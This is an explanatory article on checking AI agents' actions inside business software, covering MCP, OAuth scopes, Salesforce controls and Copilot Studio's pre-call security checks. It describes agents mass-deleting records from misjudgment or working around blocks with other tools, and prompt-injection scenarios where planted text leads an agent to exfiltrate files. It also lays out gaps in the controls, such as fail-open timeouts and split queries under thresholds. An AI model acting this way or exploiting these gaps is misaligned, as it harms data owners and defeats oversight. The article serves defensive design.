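# Monitoring and blocking the actions of AI agents inside business software

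## What an agent can do inside business software, and where it can be checked

Monitoring and blocking the actions of AI agents is a branch of computer security that deals with programs a company has deliberately given access to its systems. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human involvement in between. It acts in SaaS applications, which are business software that a vendor runs and customers use over the internet, such as Salesforce for customer records, Google Drive for files or GitHub for code. An agent with access to one of these can do much of what an employee can do there, including deleting records and sending files to outsiders. Security teams want to see such actions and stop the harmful ones before they take effect, but they disagree about where between the agent and the record to stop them.

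The range of possible actions is wide even in one product. According to Salesforce's *SObject All MCP Server*, the documentation for one of the company's connections for agents, an agent can query any type of record in the customer's database, search across several types at once, and create, update or delete records. Queries can return up to 50,000 records in one transaction, whereas the delete tool takes a single record ID per call. So a leak of the customer list may need one request, and wiping the same list takes thousands. (Some deletions spread: when an agent deletes a master record, the detail records that depend on it go too.)

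The rest of this account uses an invented example, set in a database that works the way Salesforce documents its own. A sales manager tells an agent to remove duplicate contacts from the customer database. The agent misjudges what counts as a duplicate and sets out to delete 4,000 customer records, most of them still in use. At 200 records a minute, it will finish in twenty minutes unless someone intervenes.

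### The life of a tool call

The manager's request passes through several programs before the first record goes missing. Many agents now connect these programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools offered by other software. The specification's chapter *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) distinguishes the model, the client (the program around the model, such as a chat assistant) and the server, which offers an application's operations as tools.

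The client requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it takes. The client gives the model this list and the manager's request, and the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to perform one named operation with given inputs. In the example, the early calls are queries that fetch contacts, and the later ones are deletions, each with the type of record and the ID of one contact. When the model writes a deletion call, it has only produced text, so the database has not changed and the client can still drop the call.

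If the client sends the call, it goes to the server with an access token, a credential that an application issues so that a program can act in it. The server checks the token and the inputs. The application checks whether this user may delete this record and, if so, deletes it. The result returns to the client, which passes it to the model, and the model picks the next call.

MCP has no session at the protocol level, so the protocol does not link one call to the next. A server has to keep its own count to recognize that a deletion is the 1,500th in a series. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls but gives no figure, and 200 calls a minute is not unusual for software. It also recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This helps when a date has the wrong format, but when the error is a security block, the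 model may try to do the same job with another tool.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the inputs before sending them. Both are "should" clauses, which are weaker than the "must" clauses around them. At 200 deletions a minute, the manager would have 0.3 seconds to approve or deny each one. Asking once about the whole batch would be far more sensible, but the protocol prescribes no particular way of asking, so somebody would have to build that.

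### Consent, tokens and scopes

The access token usually comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes this process for agents. The client's first request has no token, so the server rejects it and directs the client to an authorization server, which issues tokens. The client opens a browser window to the authorization server, where the manager signs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token, sometimes with a refresh token for getting new access tokens later. The client attaches the access token to every later request.

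Each token has a scope, the set of operations it permits. If a client tries to write a file with a token that only permits reading, the server returns an error saying that the scope is insufficient and which scope is needed. The client can then request a broader token. Clients should request only the scope a task requires. Engineers built this permission system for ordinary apps, and agents now use it too. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the July 2026 revision of MCP as a refinement of long-established OAuth practice, with no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

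This consent is a weak check on individual actions because the manager gives it once, for a category of operations, before the agent has chosen any records. The categories can also be broad. *Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers Are Now Generally Available* (Belmont, 2026) announced in April 2026 a separate OAuth scope that gives an agent access to MCP but not to Salesforce's older programming interfaces. The choice of server sets finer limits. Salesforce's *Standard MCP Servers Reference* lists one server for reading only, one for creating and updating, one for deleting and one for all operations, and each is off until an administrator enables it.

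Salesforce's *SObject Deletes* describes a server that can query and delete records but not create or update them, and it lists cleaning up duplicates as a proper use. An administrator who strictly follows the rule of least privilege would therefore still give the agent in the example the tools it needs to delete live customer records. Salesforce treats deletion as the riskiest kind of change and urges human review, wherever possible, before the agent invokes the tool.

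### Whose name is on the action

A token can represent a person or the program itself. Salesforce's hosted servers allow only tokens that represent a person, and there are no service accounts. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* explains that every tool call runs with the permissions of the user who authorized the connection, and that the audit log (the application's record of who did what and when) attributes the action to that user. An agent connected by a manager therefore cannot delete anything the manager could not delete by hand, but if it makes 4,000 deletions, the log attributes them all to the manager.

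Belmont presents the arrangement as a form of human control. But Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), an article on a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, argues that current systems cannot tell a user's action from an agent's, which makes investigation nearly impossible. That claim is too strong for Salesforce, whose logs put MCP traffic in its own category, so an investigator can separate it from the manager's clicks. However, the category only identifies the channel an action came through, so it is not evidence of what the manager wanted.

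The other option is to give the agent its own identity, and MCP provides for clients that act on their own behalf. The company can then set permissions narrower than any employee's, and the log identifies the agent. But if several people share one agent, it may fetch data for one person that only another is allowed to see, unless something else restricts it. A compromise is delegation, in which the token records both the user and the agent acting for them. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, a vendor's guide, recommends delegation over impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user, because delegation lets a policy treat the agent differently from the user. Impersonation may still be the only choice with older systems.

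Official guidance has not yet settled how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, or how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put both questions to the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

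### Embedded, connected and browser-operated agents

Which of these steps exist depends on how the agent reaches the application. An embedded agent is one that the application's vendor runs inside the application. Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing SaaS Agent Security* lists platforms for building such agents, including Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini for Workspace. An embedded agent's tool calls may never leave the vendor's own systems, so the customer can see or block them only where the vendor provides a way to do so.

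A connected agent runs outside the application and reaches it through a programming interface or MCP, as when an employee works with Salesforce data from Claude or ChatGPT. Its calls go through every step above and cross a network, where the customer has an opportunity to intercept them.

A browser-operated agent uses the application's web pages in the manager's signed-in session. It finds the contact and clicks Delete, and the application receives the same page requests as if the manager had clicked. The application receives no MCP tool call, and no OAuth scope limits what the agent can click.

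These kinds of agent can combine. Belmont announced that outside clients would soon be able to invoke Agentforce agents through MCP. A connected agent could then call an embedded one, and the user's request would pass through two models before reaching the record.

### Why a valid login does not settle the matter

In the example's first wrong deletion, the token is genuine and unexpired, its scope covers the call, and the manager has permission to delete contacts. Every check passes, but the record belongs to a live customer. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization establishes which operations that caller may perform, but neither establishes whether this contact is a duplicate. Microsoft researchers describe the same difficulty in agents under attack, whose unintended behavior "operates entirely within the agent's allowed permissions" and so escapes traditional controls.

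The same 4,000 calls could have quite different causes. In the example, the agent made a wrong assumption about a vague instruction, and no attacker was involved. Suresh Sridharan of Saviynt, an identity-security vendor, told SC Media that a request to clean up some folders might mean organizing them or deleting them. He also described an agent that pursues a legitimate goal through an illegitimate step, retrieving every user's sales opportunities in order to pick out one user's.

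Another cause is prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads leads it to follow someone else's instructions. A line hidden in the notes field of one contact could start the same deletions. Microsoft describes a similar scenario in which an insider edits a shared document that a company agent will summarize. The planted text tells the agent to open a confidential file that the insider cannot access and email its contents to an outside address. Microsoft built its scenarios to demonstrate its own product and says they are inspired by observed and emerging techniques, so they are evidence of how such an attack would work but not of how often one happens.

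An attacker who copies a token from the client's storage or a server's logs can send the deletion requests from any script, without involving the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that such requests "appear legitimate to resource servers". To limit the damage, the specification says that authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens and that each MCP server must reject tokens issued for another server. A check built into the agent's own software cannot stop these requests because they never pass through it.

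### Enforcement points and Anderson's test

Any protection against these harms needs an enforcement point, where software can stop an action, and a decision service, which judges the proposed action and tells the enforcement point what to do. The two can be in the same program or run by different companies. In Microsoft's design, Copilot Studio pauses before each tool runs and sends the planned action to Defender, a separate security product, which replies to allow or block it. In principle, a decision service could also reply with a hold, which suspends the action until a person approves or refuses it. MCP now supports a reply that could convey a hold, in which the server requests more input and the client repeats the call with the person's response.

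When the decision service is separate from the enforcement point, it may fail to answer. An enforcement point that fails open then allows the action, and one that fails closed refuses it. If the service went down for five minutes in the middle of the example, failing open would lose 1,000 records. Failing closed would protect them but also halt every other agent task that depends on the same check.

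The standard for judging such a mechanism is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Defenses at the time aimed at keeping outsiders out. Anderson's panel worried about the "malicious user", who already has legitimate access, and concluded that the defense must sit where the system controls what a program does on a user's behalf. The report called the idea a reference monitor: the system compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that carries this out has to meet these requirements:

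- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough that analysts can test it completely.

These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson applied them to a Honeywell computer of the day whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called on the supervisor, part of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the check, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Much the same argument applies to agents. A check in the MCP client misses whatever the agent does through a browser, and a decision service that relies on a large language model is far from small and testable.

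The test also has limits. Anderson assumed that the system has positively identified every user at all times, which isn't true when someone uses a stolen token. Even a perfect reference monitor would allow the action in the running example. The report describes permissions as a grid with users down the side, files and devices across the top, and an entry such as "read" or "delete" in each cell. The manager's cell for contacts contains "delete", but it doesn't specify how many contacts the manager may delete, how fast or why. Anderson's requirements therefore test where a check is placed and how far anyone can trust it to run. Deciding what the check should allow is a separate problem, and probably the harder one for agents.

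### Five views of where protection belongs

Anderson also held that a system is unlikely to become secure through later additions. That favors checks inside the application, which the customer does not control. Most alternatives are attempts to add protection from outside, and a company can use several together. In the table, a gateway is a server that an agent's requests must pass through to reach applications.

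| View | What it would mean for the 4,000 deletions | An existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the application | The application refuses or holds deletions that break its own rules | Salesforce's user permissions |
| Ask a security service | The agent's platform asks for a verdict before each deletion | Microsoft's Defender with Copilot Studio |
| Route through a gateway | A server on the path compares each deletion with policy and the agent's purpose | Saviynt's access gateway, in SC Media |
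| Watch the logs | Security staff or software notice the run of deletions and cut off the agent | Palo Alto Networks' tools to pause or terminate risky agents |
| Make changes reversible | The deletions go ahead and someone restores the records | Salesforce's Recycle Bin, which keeps deleted records for up to 15 days |

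## Checking inside the application

The application is the last program to act on a record, whatever route an agent takes to reach it. A check there applies to MCP calls, browser clicks and requests sent with a stolen token, so this view comes closest of the five to Anderson's rule that the system must invoke the check on every access.

The application also has the most information about the record. A security product elsewhere on the path can detect a request to delete the contact with a certain ID, but Salesforce can look up who owns that contact, which company it belongs to and whether a sale is in progress. Vendors build on this advantage when they urge customers to extend their existing controls to agents. Salesforce says its own Agentforce agents inherit the security architecture that already governs employees, and that customers who want closer monitoring and enforcement can buy further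 products. Agents that connect from outside can do only what their users can.

How much protection that gives depends on the user. The sales manager in the running example can do a great deal.

### Permissions and sharing in Salesforce

Salesforce checks in stages whether a user may act on a record. Object permissions determine whether the user may create, read, edit or delete records of a given type, such as contacts. Field-level security hides or locks single fields, such as a customer's discount. Sharing settings then determine which records the user can reach. They usually start from ownership, so a record's owner and the managers above the owner in the company's hierarchy can delete it. Sharing rules let other colleagues read or edit records, but not delete them.

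In a company with this setup, the manager's agent cannot delete contacts that belong to another manager's team. If 1,500 of the 4,000 contacts belong to another team, those deletions fail and the other 2,500 succeed. Sharing limits the damage to the manager's own customers, who are the ones the manager sent the agent to work on.

An administrator can also limit which agents connect. Each outside product needs an external client app, a registration that the administrator creates in Salesforce. Salesforce (2026) recommends a separate registration for each product, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor, so that the company can control and audit them individually. By default, every user can connect through a registration, but the administrator can restrict it to users with a particular permission set or to particular network addresses.

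An administrator can't use the registration to control which of Salesforce's MCP servers each product may use, for example to give Claude the read-only server and Cursor the one that deletes. Once the deletion server is active, whether a connected user's agent can delete a contact depends mainly on that user's own delete permission. The sign-in lasts for a year by default, so a connection that the manager approved in January for writing summaries still works in December. Salesforce advises shorter lifetimes in production.

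Administrators can attach a hint to a tool, for instance that it is destructive and the agent should ask the user before running it. The application supplies the hint, but the agent's own software has to enforce it. Salesforce describes these hints as "not strictly a security measure", because that software may ignore them.

### Transaction Security Policies

Permissions control which records a user can read, but usually not how many, and many companies want to stop employees from taking an entire contact list. In Salesforce, an administrator can write a Transaction Security Policy, a rule that specifies an event, a condition and an action. *Get Started with Transaction Security*, a Salesforce training unit for administrators, gives an example in which the event is a user running or exporting a report and the condition is that the export covers more than 1,000 rows. The action can be to block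 the export, require multi-factor authentication, or do nothing while the administrator tests the rule. Any of these can include a notification by email or in the app.

Administrators can write simple conditions with menus, but anything more complicated needs Apex, Salesforce's programming language. The check is synchronous, so the user's action waits while Salesforce evaluates the policy, according to Salesforce's *An Architect’s Guide to Event Monitoring*. The check can therefore block the action, unlike the log files, which can arrive an hour later. Salesforce's *Get to Know Real-Time Events and Transaction Security* lists two requirements: an Enterprise, Unlimited or Developer edition, and a subscription, at extra cost, to either Event Monitoring or Shield, a larger security package that includes Event Monitoring.

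A policy can respond only to events on Salesforce's list, which doesn't include editing or deleting a record such as a contact. *TransactionSecurityPolicy*, Salesforce's current developer reference, lists sixteen events. Of these, five concern logins and stolen sessions. Seven concern access to data through queries, lists, reports, bulk downloads, files or guest accounts, and the file event also covers uploads. Two concern changes to system setup and permissions. ApiEvent, the event for calls to the programming interface, is defined to cover only read-only calls.

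The remaining two events detect anomalies. One fires when a user's calls to the programming interface differ enough from that user's history, and the other covers unusual activity that fits no other category. A burst of 4,000 deletions might well trigger one of them, but Salesforce doesn't document either as a control on deletion, and a company that relied on them would depend on a statistical model detecting the deletions in time. Salesforce also has events that track a user's clicks through the web pages, which would be useful against a browser-operated agent, but its training table does not mark them as usable in a policy.

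So Transaction Security Policies mainly defend against disclosure. Salesforce's suggestions for governing Agentforce agents fit this: block an agent that queries an unusually large dataset, block access to sensitive fields, and alert the security team. Salesforce also calls report exports one of the most common ways for data to leave, and is tightening the default with a ready-made policy on them for customers with the paid products. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, reported that from June 2026 the policy would ask users for a second factor before they export more than 10,000 records.

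For an agent, a demand for a second factor works rather like a hold, since a person has to respond. But the prompt may not always appear. According to a note in the developer reference, Lightning Experience, Salesforce's main web interface, doesn't support two-factor prompts in these policies, and Salesforce blocks the action there instead. That seems to conflict with the newer announcements, so a customer should test whether Salesforce shows the prompt or blocks the action.

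An agent can also escape the default policy without trying to. The 4,000 contacts in the example would fit in a single report export, well under the limit of 10,000. A connected agent doesn't even need reports, because one MCP query can return up to 50,000 records. A policy on ApiEvent seems suited to monitoring such queries but may not catch them, because Salesforce describes the event as capturing requests through two older interfaces, the SOAP API and the Bulk API, and doesn't mention MCP. The policy needs to be tested with a query from a hosted MCP server before anyone relies on it.

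An agent can also stay under a threshold by splitting up its work, for example by fetching contacts 200 at a time. To catch this, the policy would need a running total. Salesforce Ben advises that a policy's code should respond quickly and only read data, not write it. Code that follows this advice can't save a running total, so it has to look up the earlier queries in stored events.

### What can stop a deletion

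The simplest control is to take away the permission to delete. Many companies do this for accounts, the records that represent customer companies, because deleting an account also deletes the contacts, sales opportunities and support cases attached to it. But users who merge duplicate accounts need this permission in Salesforce, because a merge deletes one of the accounts.

Salesforce's *Use a Custom Error Element and Flow to Prevent Record Deletion* presents a way out of this bind from Jeff Susich, a consultant and trainer. His users could merge duplicates, but they were also deleting accounts they should have kept. Salesforce already refuses to delete an account that has support cases or won opportunities. Susich wanted to protect any account with contacts or opportunities of any kind. His solution is a flow, an automated procedure that an administrator assembles on screen, and it runs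 when someone deletes an account, before the record goes:

1. The flow fetches the contacts attached to the account.
2. It fetches the opportunities attached to the account.
3. If it finds any of either, it returns an error message and the account stays. If it finds none, the deletion goes ahead.

Validation rules, the usual way to check data in Salesforce, run when a user saves a record, not when a user deletes one. Until the Winter '24 release, a company that wanted to prevent deletions therefore had to write a trigger, which is a piece of Apex code that runs when a record changes. Triggers are still the more flexible option. A delete trigger examines each record and attaches an error to the ones that must be kept. According to Salesforce's *Trigger Exceptions*, if the batch came through the bulk programming interface, Salesforce skips the refused records and processes the rest, but if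 it came from other Apex code, a single error reverses the whole operation. If the trigger itself crashes, Salesforce marks every record with an error and stops, so none of the records are deleted.

Suppose the company in the example has built a flow like Susich's for contacts. It blocks the deletion of any contact that has an open opportunity or has exchanged emails with the company in the past year. The agent tries to delete all 4,000 contacts, and the flow protects the 3,000 that meet the condition. The agent deletes the other 1,000 in five minutes, including people the company met at a trade fair last week and hasn't written to yet. The flow protected every contact that matched its author's idea of a live customer, without taking up staff time, and it would have done the same against a browser-operated agent or a stolen token.

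A limit on how quickly a user can delete contacts would be a useful addition. The agent deletes one record per call, so each run of the trigger checks only a single contact, and a single deletion looks normal. To enforce a limit, the trigger would have to look up how many contacts the same user had deleted in the past hour. A limit of 100 would stop the agent after thirty seconds, but it would stop a legitimate cleanup just as quickly, so the company would need a procedure for letting the cleanup continue. Neither Salesforce's flow example nor its trigger documentation includes a way to put a deletion on hold, since the code only accepts or refuses it.

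The wording of the refusal also matters because the model will read it. Susich's flow addresses the user by first name and names the account, which is polite to a person. But an agent told that it can't delete a contact because the contact has an open opportunity could delete the opportunity and try again. It could do this without malice, simply to complete its goal, if it has a tool that can reach opportunities. Salesforce already warns administrators that giving too much detail about a Transaction Security Policy in a message can help a malicious user. A sensible rule for agents would also protect the related records, and its message would tell the agent to stop and ask the manager.

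All of this assumes that the agent can't change the rules. Salesforce's traditional OAuth scope for programs gives access to all of Salesforce's programming interfaces, including those that change the system's configuration. An agent connected with that scope might be able to switch off the flow. The newer scope for MCP excludes those interfaces. This helps keep the check tamper-proof, in Anderson's terms, which may be a better reason to adopt the newer scope than any single operation it removes.

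### GitHub, Google Drive and Microsoft 365

GitHub, where companies keep their source code, is better prepared for this than Salesforce, mostly because programmers have long wanted protection from each other's changes. A company can protect a branch, which is one line of development in a project. Anyone who wants to change a protected branch has to open a pull request, a proposal that others review, and wait for someone to approve it. Nobody can delete the branch unless an administrator allows it. Rulesets apply similar rules across many projects and list who may bypass them. When GitHub launched its coding agent in 2025, it restricted the agent to its own branches and did not let the person who had requested the work give the required approval.

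A pull request is in effect a hold on a change, and developers used pull requests routinely before agents arrived. A customer database has no such step before a contact is deleted. However, GitHub's branch rules don't stop an agent from reading private code and pasting it elsewhere. GitHub does have some protection against leaking passwords and keys. Its push protection scans incoming code and rejects it if it contains a recognizable credential, although by default the person sending the code can override the rejection by giving a reason.

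File stores offer more control over sharing than over deletion or overwriting. In Google Drive, administrators can forbid sharing outside the company, or write data-loss rules that block the sharing of files that have certain labels or contain, say, card numbers. These controls don't prevent an agent from deleting or overwriting a file that its user can edit. Microsoft 365 has similar controls on sharing, and its sensitivity labels can also encrypt a file and limit who may open or edit it. Its retention labels can block the deletion of files that the company has declared official records, but few companies would declare every working document an official record.

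| Control | Stops a harmful write or deletion? | Stops a disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce delete permission, flows and triggers | Yes | No |
| Salesforce Transaction Security Policies | Not for ordinary records | Yes, for large queries, exports and downloads |
| GitHub protected branches and rulesets | Yes, for code on those branches | No |
| GitHub push protection | Only if the code contains a credential | Yes, for that credential |
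| Google Drive sharing limits and data-loss rules | No | Yes, for sharing outside the company |
| Microsoft 365 sharing limits and data-loss rules | No | Yes, for sharing outside the company |
| Microsoft 365 sensitivity labels | Partly, by limiting who may edit | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 retention labels | Yes, for deletion of declared records | No |

### What the application cannot know

The main objection to relying on the application is that it doesn't receive the user's request. Salesforce suggests prompts for its deletion tool such as finding all leads with the same email address and deleting the older copies, or removing every contact that has no account and no activity. Either instruction would be a fair standard for judging the deletions that follow, but it stays in the conversation between the user and the agent, and the application receives only a record type and an ID. The application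 can therefore check whether a contact has an open opportunity, but not whether it is one of the duplicates the user wanted removed.

In its documentation, Salesforce recommends its full-access server to companies that want an agent to have the same permissions as its user, "trusting them to prompt appropriately", with the permission system as a safety net. It also advises having a person review deletions. That review likewise depends on the model and the client, where the purpose of a deletion is known, and the application cannot check whether anyone followed the advice.

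The objection that the application can't tell an agent from its user is weaker, at least for connected agents. Salesforce marks MCP traffic in its logs, and registering each product separately helps identify which one the traffic came from. But the permission system doesn't use this information, so a company that wants to let the manager delete contacts by hand but not through an agent has to withhold the deletion tool from the agent. It can't do this with an agent that operates a browser.

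Checking inside the application also requires separate rules for each one. Susich's flow works only in Salesforce. A company with fifty applications would need fifty sets of rules, in whatever form each vendor offers, and some vendors offer little. Workday's *Setup Considerations* describes a security framework specifically for agents in its personnel software, with its own concepts to learn. In addition, no single application has a record of a whole task that crosses several of them. If an agent reads a price list in Salesforce, saves it to Drive and emails it to a supplier, each application records one unremarkable action. This is probably the strongest argument for a check outside the applications, and it gets stronger as a company's agents take on longer tasks.

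### Narrower access for agents

Defenders of the application's controls reply that most of these problems come from giving agents too much access. If an agent can't delete contacts, no one needs to judge whether a deletion is appropriate. Salesforce tells customers to design permissions specifically for the agent, "not as a byproduct of a human user's access needs", and to remove any permissions outside its task.

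Vendors already provide ways to control agents inside their applications. If Salesforce's read-only server gives an agent too much access, an administrator can define named queries, which are fixed queries the agent can run without being able to write its own. Salesforce's *SObject Mutations* explains that the create-and-update server omits deletion because deletion should require a more deliberate process. Workday gives each agent a unique identity, as it does each worker. Microsoft offers a preview toolkit for agents in Dynamics 365 Business Central, an accounting product. Each agent has explicit permission sets, and an administrator can find out which permissions a workflow needs by recording them.

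Recording suits an agent that repeats the same process every day. *Least Privilege in AI Agents and Agentic Identity*, an article from the authorization vendor Permit.io, argues that an agent may instead assemble its process as it goes, from the prompt, the tools' descriptions and the results so far. In that case, the article says, nobody can record the permissions in advance, and each action has to be authorized when the agent attempts it. Permit.io sells this kind of product. The argument seems right for general-purpose assistants, but much less so for an agent that files expense claims.

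Separate accounts for agents can also cause problems. Agentforce agents that serve customers run under a dedicated account, while those that assist employees use the employee's own access. Obsidian Security, a security vendor, calls this choice of account the largest source of excess privilege in Agentforce and describes dedicated accounts with permissions close to an administrator's. It gives no figures, but it is plausible that excess permissions go unnoticed, because they don't stop an agent from working the way missing permissions do. The Permit.io article adds that when a log lists every action under one agent account, reviewers can't tell which person was behind each action or why.

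Salesforce bans service accounts for connected agents, which rules out the shared version of this arrangement. The company calls it an anti-pattern and has no plans to let programs connect without a person. The ban keeps each agent linked to a named employee, but it also gives the agent that employee's permissions, which makes it harder to follow the advice to design permissions for the agent. A company could create a second login with fewer permissions for the manager to use only with agents. That would cost another user license, and the manager would have to remember to use it.

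An agent that can't delete records can still ruin them. With only the create-and-update server, it could overwrite 4,000 email addresses with blanks. The Recycle Bin couldn't restore them, because it keeps deleted records but not the old values of changed fields. Which access is safe depends on the damage a company wants to prevent.

In the running example, the most helpful change would be to replace the tool that deletes any contact with one that merges two contacts. Salesforce lets customers build custom tools with their own logic, and recommends them for conditions that ordinary permissions can't express. The agent would supply both contacts' IDs, and the tool would compare names, email addresses and employers and refuse the merge unless they matched. The administrator would leave the deletion server off. This deals with much of the objection about purpose. The application still can't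 see what the manager typed, but a merge request implies that the two records are for the same person, and the application can check that. A custom tool could also cap the number of merges per hour or list them for the manager to approve.

Somebody has to write and maintain that tool, and then another one for the next task. The tool would also need a good definition of a duplicate. If two people named Maria Garcia worked for the same firm and shared its sales@ address, their records would pass the comparison and the tool would merge them.

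## Asking a security service before each tool call

The case for having the agent's platform consult a security service before each tool call is that the platform is the only point on the route where all the relevant information is available together. It has the manager's instruction to remove duplicates, which never reaches Salesforce, along with the rest of the conversation, the query results the agent has read and the deletion it proposes. A check there could detect that a contact the agent is about to delete doesn't resemble any other contact in the results.

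Microsoft's security researchers compare an agent's tools to the ability to run code, because an attacker who can influence the agent's plan can make it do anything the tools permit. They therefore think each tool call deserves as much scrutiny as a program that is about to run.

In September 2025, Microsoft released a public preview of an interface for such checks in Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents. A customer can connect Microsoft Defender, another vendor's service, or one it has written itself.

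### From the user's message to the verdict

Copilot Studio has an orchestrator, a component that uses a language model to plan the agent's steps and choose its tools. Microsoft's developer reference for the interface sets out what happens each time the orchestrator intends to use a tool:

1. The orchestrator picks the tool and fills in its inputs.
2. Copilot Studio sends a description of the planned call to the security service, at an address that an administrator has registered.
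3. The service replies with a single yes-or-no value for whether to block the call. It can add a numeric code and an explanation.
4. If the answer is to allow, the tool runs. If the answer is to block, it doesn't run, and the agent stops and informs the user.

The description in step 2 contains the user's message, the orchestrator's stated reason for choosing the tool, recent chat messages and the recent outputs of other tools. It gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts, along with the values the agent wants to use. It also identifies the agent, the user, the company and any event that started the agent. A service can rely on receiving the user's message, the tool, the inputs and the agent's identity, but the reason, the chat history, the earlier outputs and the user's identity are optional.

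The description can also include the ID of the plan the call belongs to. MCP doesn't link one call to the next, so the ID could help with a long run of deletions. If all 4,000 deletions belonged to one plan, a service that kept its own count could block the 101st.

### An email with an unexpected recipient

Microsoft illustrates the interface with an invented email. The table lists the main fields and what a security service could learn from each.

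| Field | Value in the example | What the service could learn |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | A request to send an email to the customer | The user has one recipient in mind |
| Orchestrator's reason | The user wants to notify the customer | The choice of an email tool fits the request |
| Chat history | The agent asked which customer, and the user named John Doe | Who the recipient should be |
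| Earlier tool output | A lookup by name returned one email address | Which address belongs to John Doe |
| Tool definition | A tool that sends email, with fields for a recipient and a blind copy | The email can have a hidden recipient |
| Input values | John Doe's address as recipient, and a hacker's address as blind copy | The second address appears nowhere else |
| Identities | IDs for the agent, the user, the company and the triggering event | Which company's rules apply, and to whom |

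The service in the example blocks the email and explains that the blind-copy field contains a noncompliant address.

A blind copy to an unfamiliar address can be legitimate, since some companies have their staff blind-copy a special address so that the customer database files the email. In this conversation, the user asked for one recipient and the lookup returned one address, so the other address came from somewhere else. It could have come from the agent's standing instructions, which none of the documented fields contains. A service that blocked every address missing from the conversation would block the filing copy unless someone gave it a list of approved addresses. With such a list it would hardly need the conversation, and a mail system could apply the same rule.

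The conversation is more useful in the running example, where no list of approved contacts could determine which deletions to allow. Suppose the company had built the manager's agent in Copilot Studio. With each deletion, the service would receive the instruction to remove duplicates and possibly the query results. It could search those results for another contact with the same email address and block the deletion if it found none. It should give little weight to the orchestrator's reason for the deletion, because the same model misjudged the duplicates and would presumably have written that the contact was one. The service might also stop receiving the query results partway through, because Copilot Studio sends only recent tool outputs, and after a few hundred deletions those could all be confirmations of earlier deletions.

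Some services don't use everything they receive. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors* describes AIDR, a product of the security vendor CrowdStrike that receives the whole description but analyzes only the tool's name and inputs. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* describes a service that analyzes users' prompts for malicious intent. In the running example, CrowdStrike's service would examine each deletion without considering the instruction, and Palo Alto's would examine the instruction, which is innocent. As documented, neither service compares the action with the request, although that comparison was the reason for putting the check on the agent's platform. Zenity, another security vendor, states that it analyzes the full context, including the conversation and earlier outputs. Microsoft makes a similar claim for Defender.

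### One second to answer

The service must reply within 1,000 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the agent treats the call as approved and runs the tool, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported at the launch. If 1 percent of the checks in the running example were late, 40 deletions would run unchecked. Even if every reply took only half a second, the 4,000 checks would add 33 minutes to the twenty-minute job.

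Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on whether an administrator can change what happens when the security service misses the deadline. The setup guide describes a setting that applies when the service returns an error or doesn't respond in time. By default the agent carries on, but the administrator can choose to block instead. A later note in the same guide says the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second, and neither the note nor the developer reference mentions an exception. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* also says that the administrator's configuration determines what Copilot Studio does after one second. Perhaps Microsoft added the setting later and left the older wording in place. A customer who depends on blocking can check whether the setting works by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before answering.

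Copilot Studio doesn't consult the service for classic agents, which follow conversation topics and sequences of actions that a person laid out in advance. These agents are unlikely to improvise a deletion, but they can still delete the wrong records if their author made a mistake.

The service also can't pause or change an action. In the email example, it can't remove the blind copy and send the rest, so John Doe receives nothing. CrowdStrike's service supports rules that alter data, for example by redacting it, but with Copilot Studio such a rule only reports what it found and lets the call proceed unchanged. A customer who relied on an existing rule to redact card numbers would therefore send them out unredacted.

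Finally, the service checks each tool call before the tool runs, not after. If a tool returns a document with a planted instruction in it, the orchestrator's model reads the document first, and the service can intervene only when the agent tries to act on the instruction.

### Microsoft's Defender scenarios

Microsoft's researchers published three scenarios in which Defender uses this interface to stop an attack. In one, a finance agent processes every email sent to a company's invoice address, copying the payment details into the customer database and sending a confirmation. An attacker emails what appears to be an invoice, but hidden instructions in it tell the agent to search its reference documents for sensitive information and send it back. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never reads the documents.

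In the scenario with the edited shared document, Defender acts later, after the agent has opened the confidential file. It blocks the email that would have sent out the file's contents. In the remaining scenario, an attacker asks a support chatbot on a public website a series of questions to discover its tools and sources of information. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls.

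These are demonstrations, so Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks the researchers tried, how many Defender missed or how much legitimate work it blocked. Customers can collect these figures themselves, because Copilot Studio logs every exchange with the security service. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) says that Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, also logs the agents' outbound tool calls.

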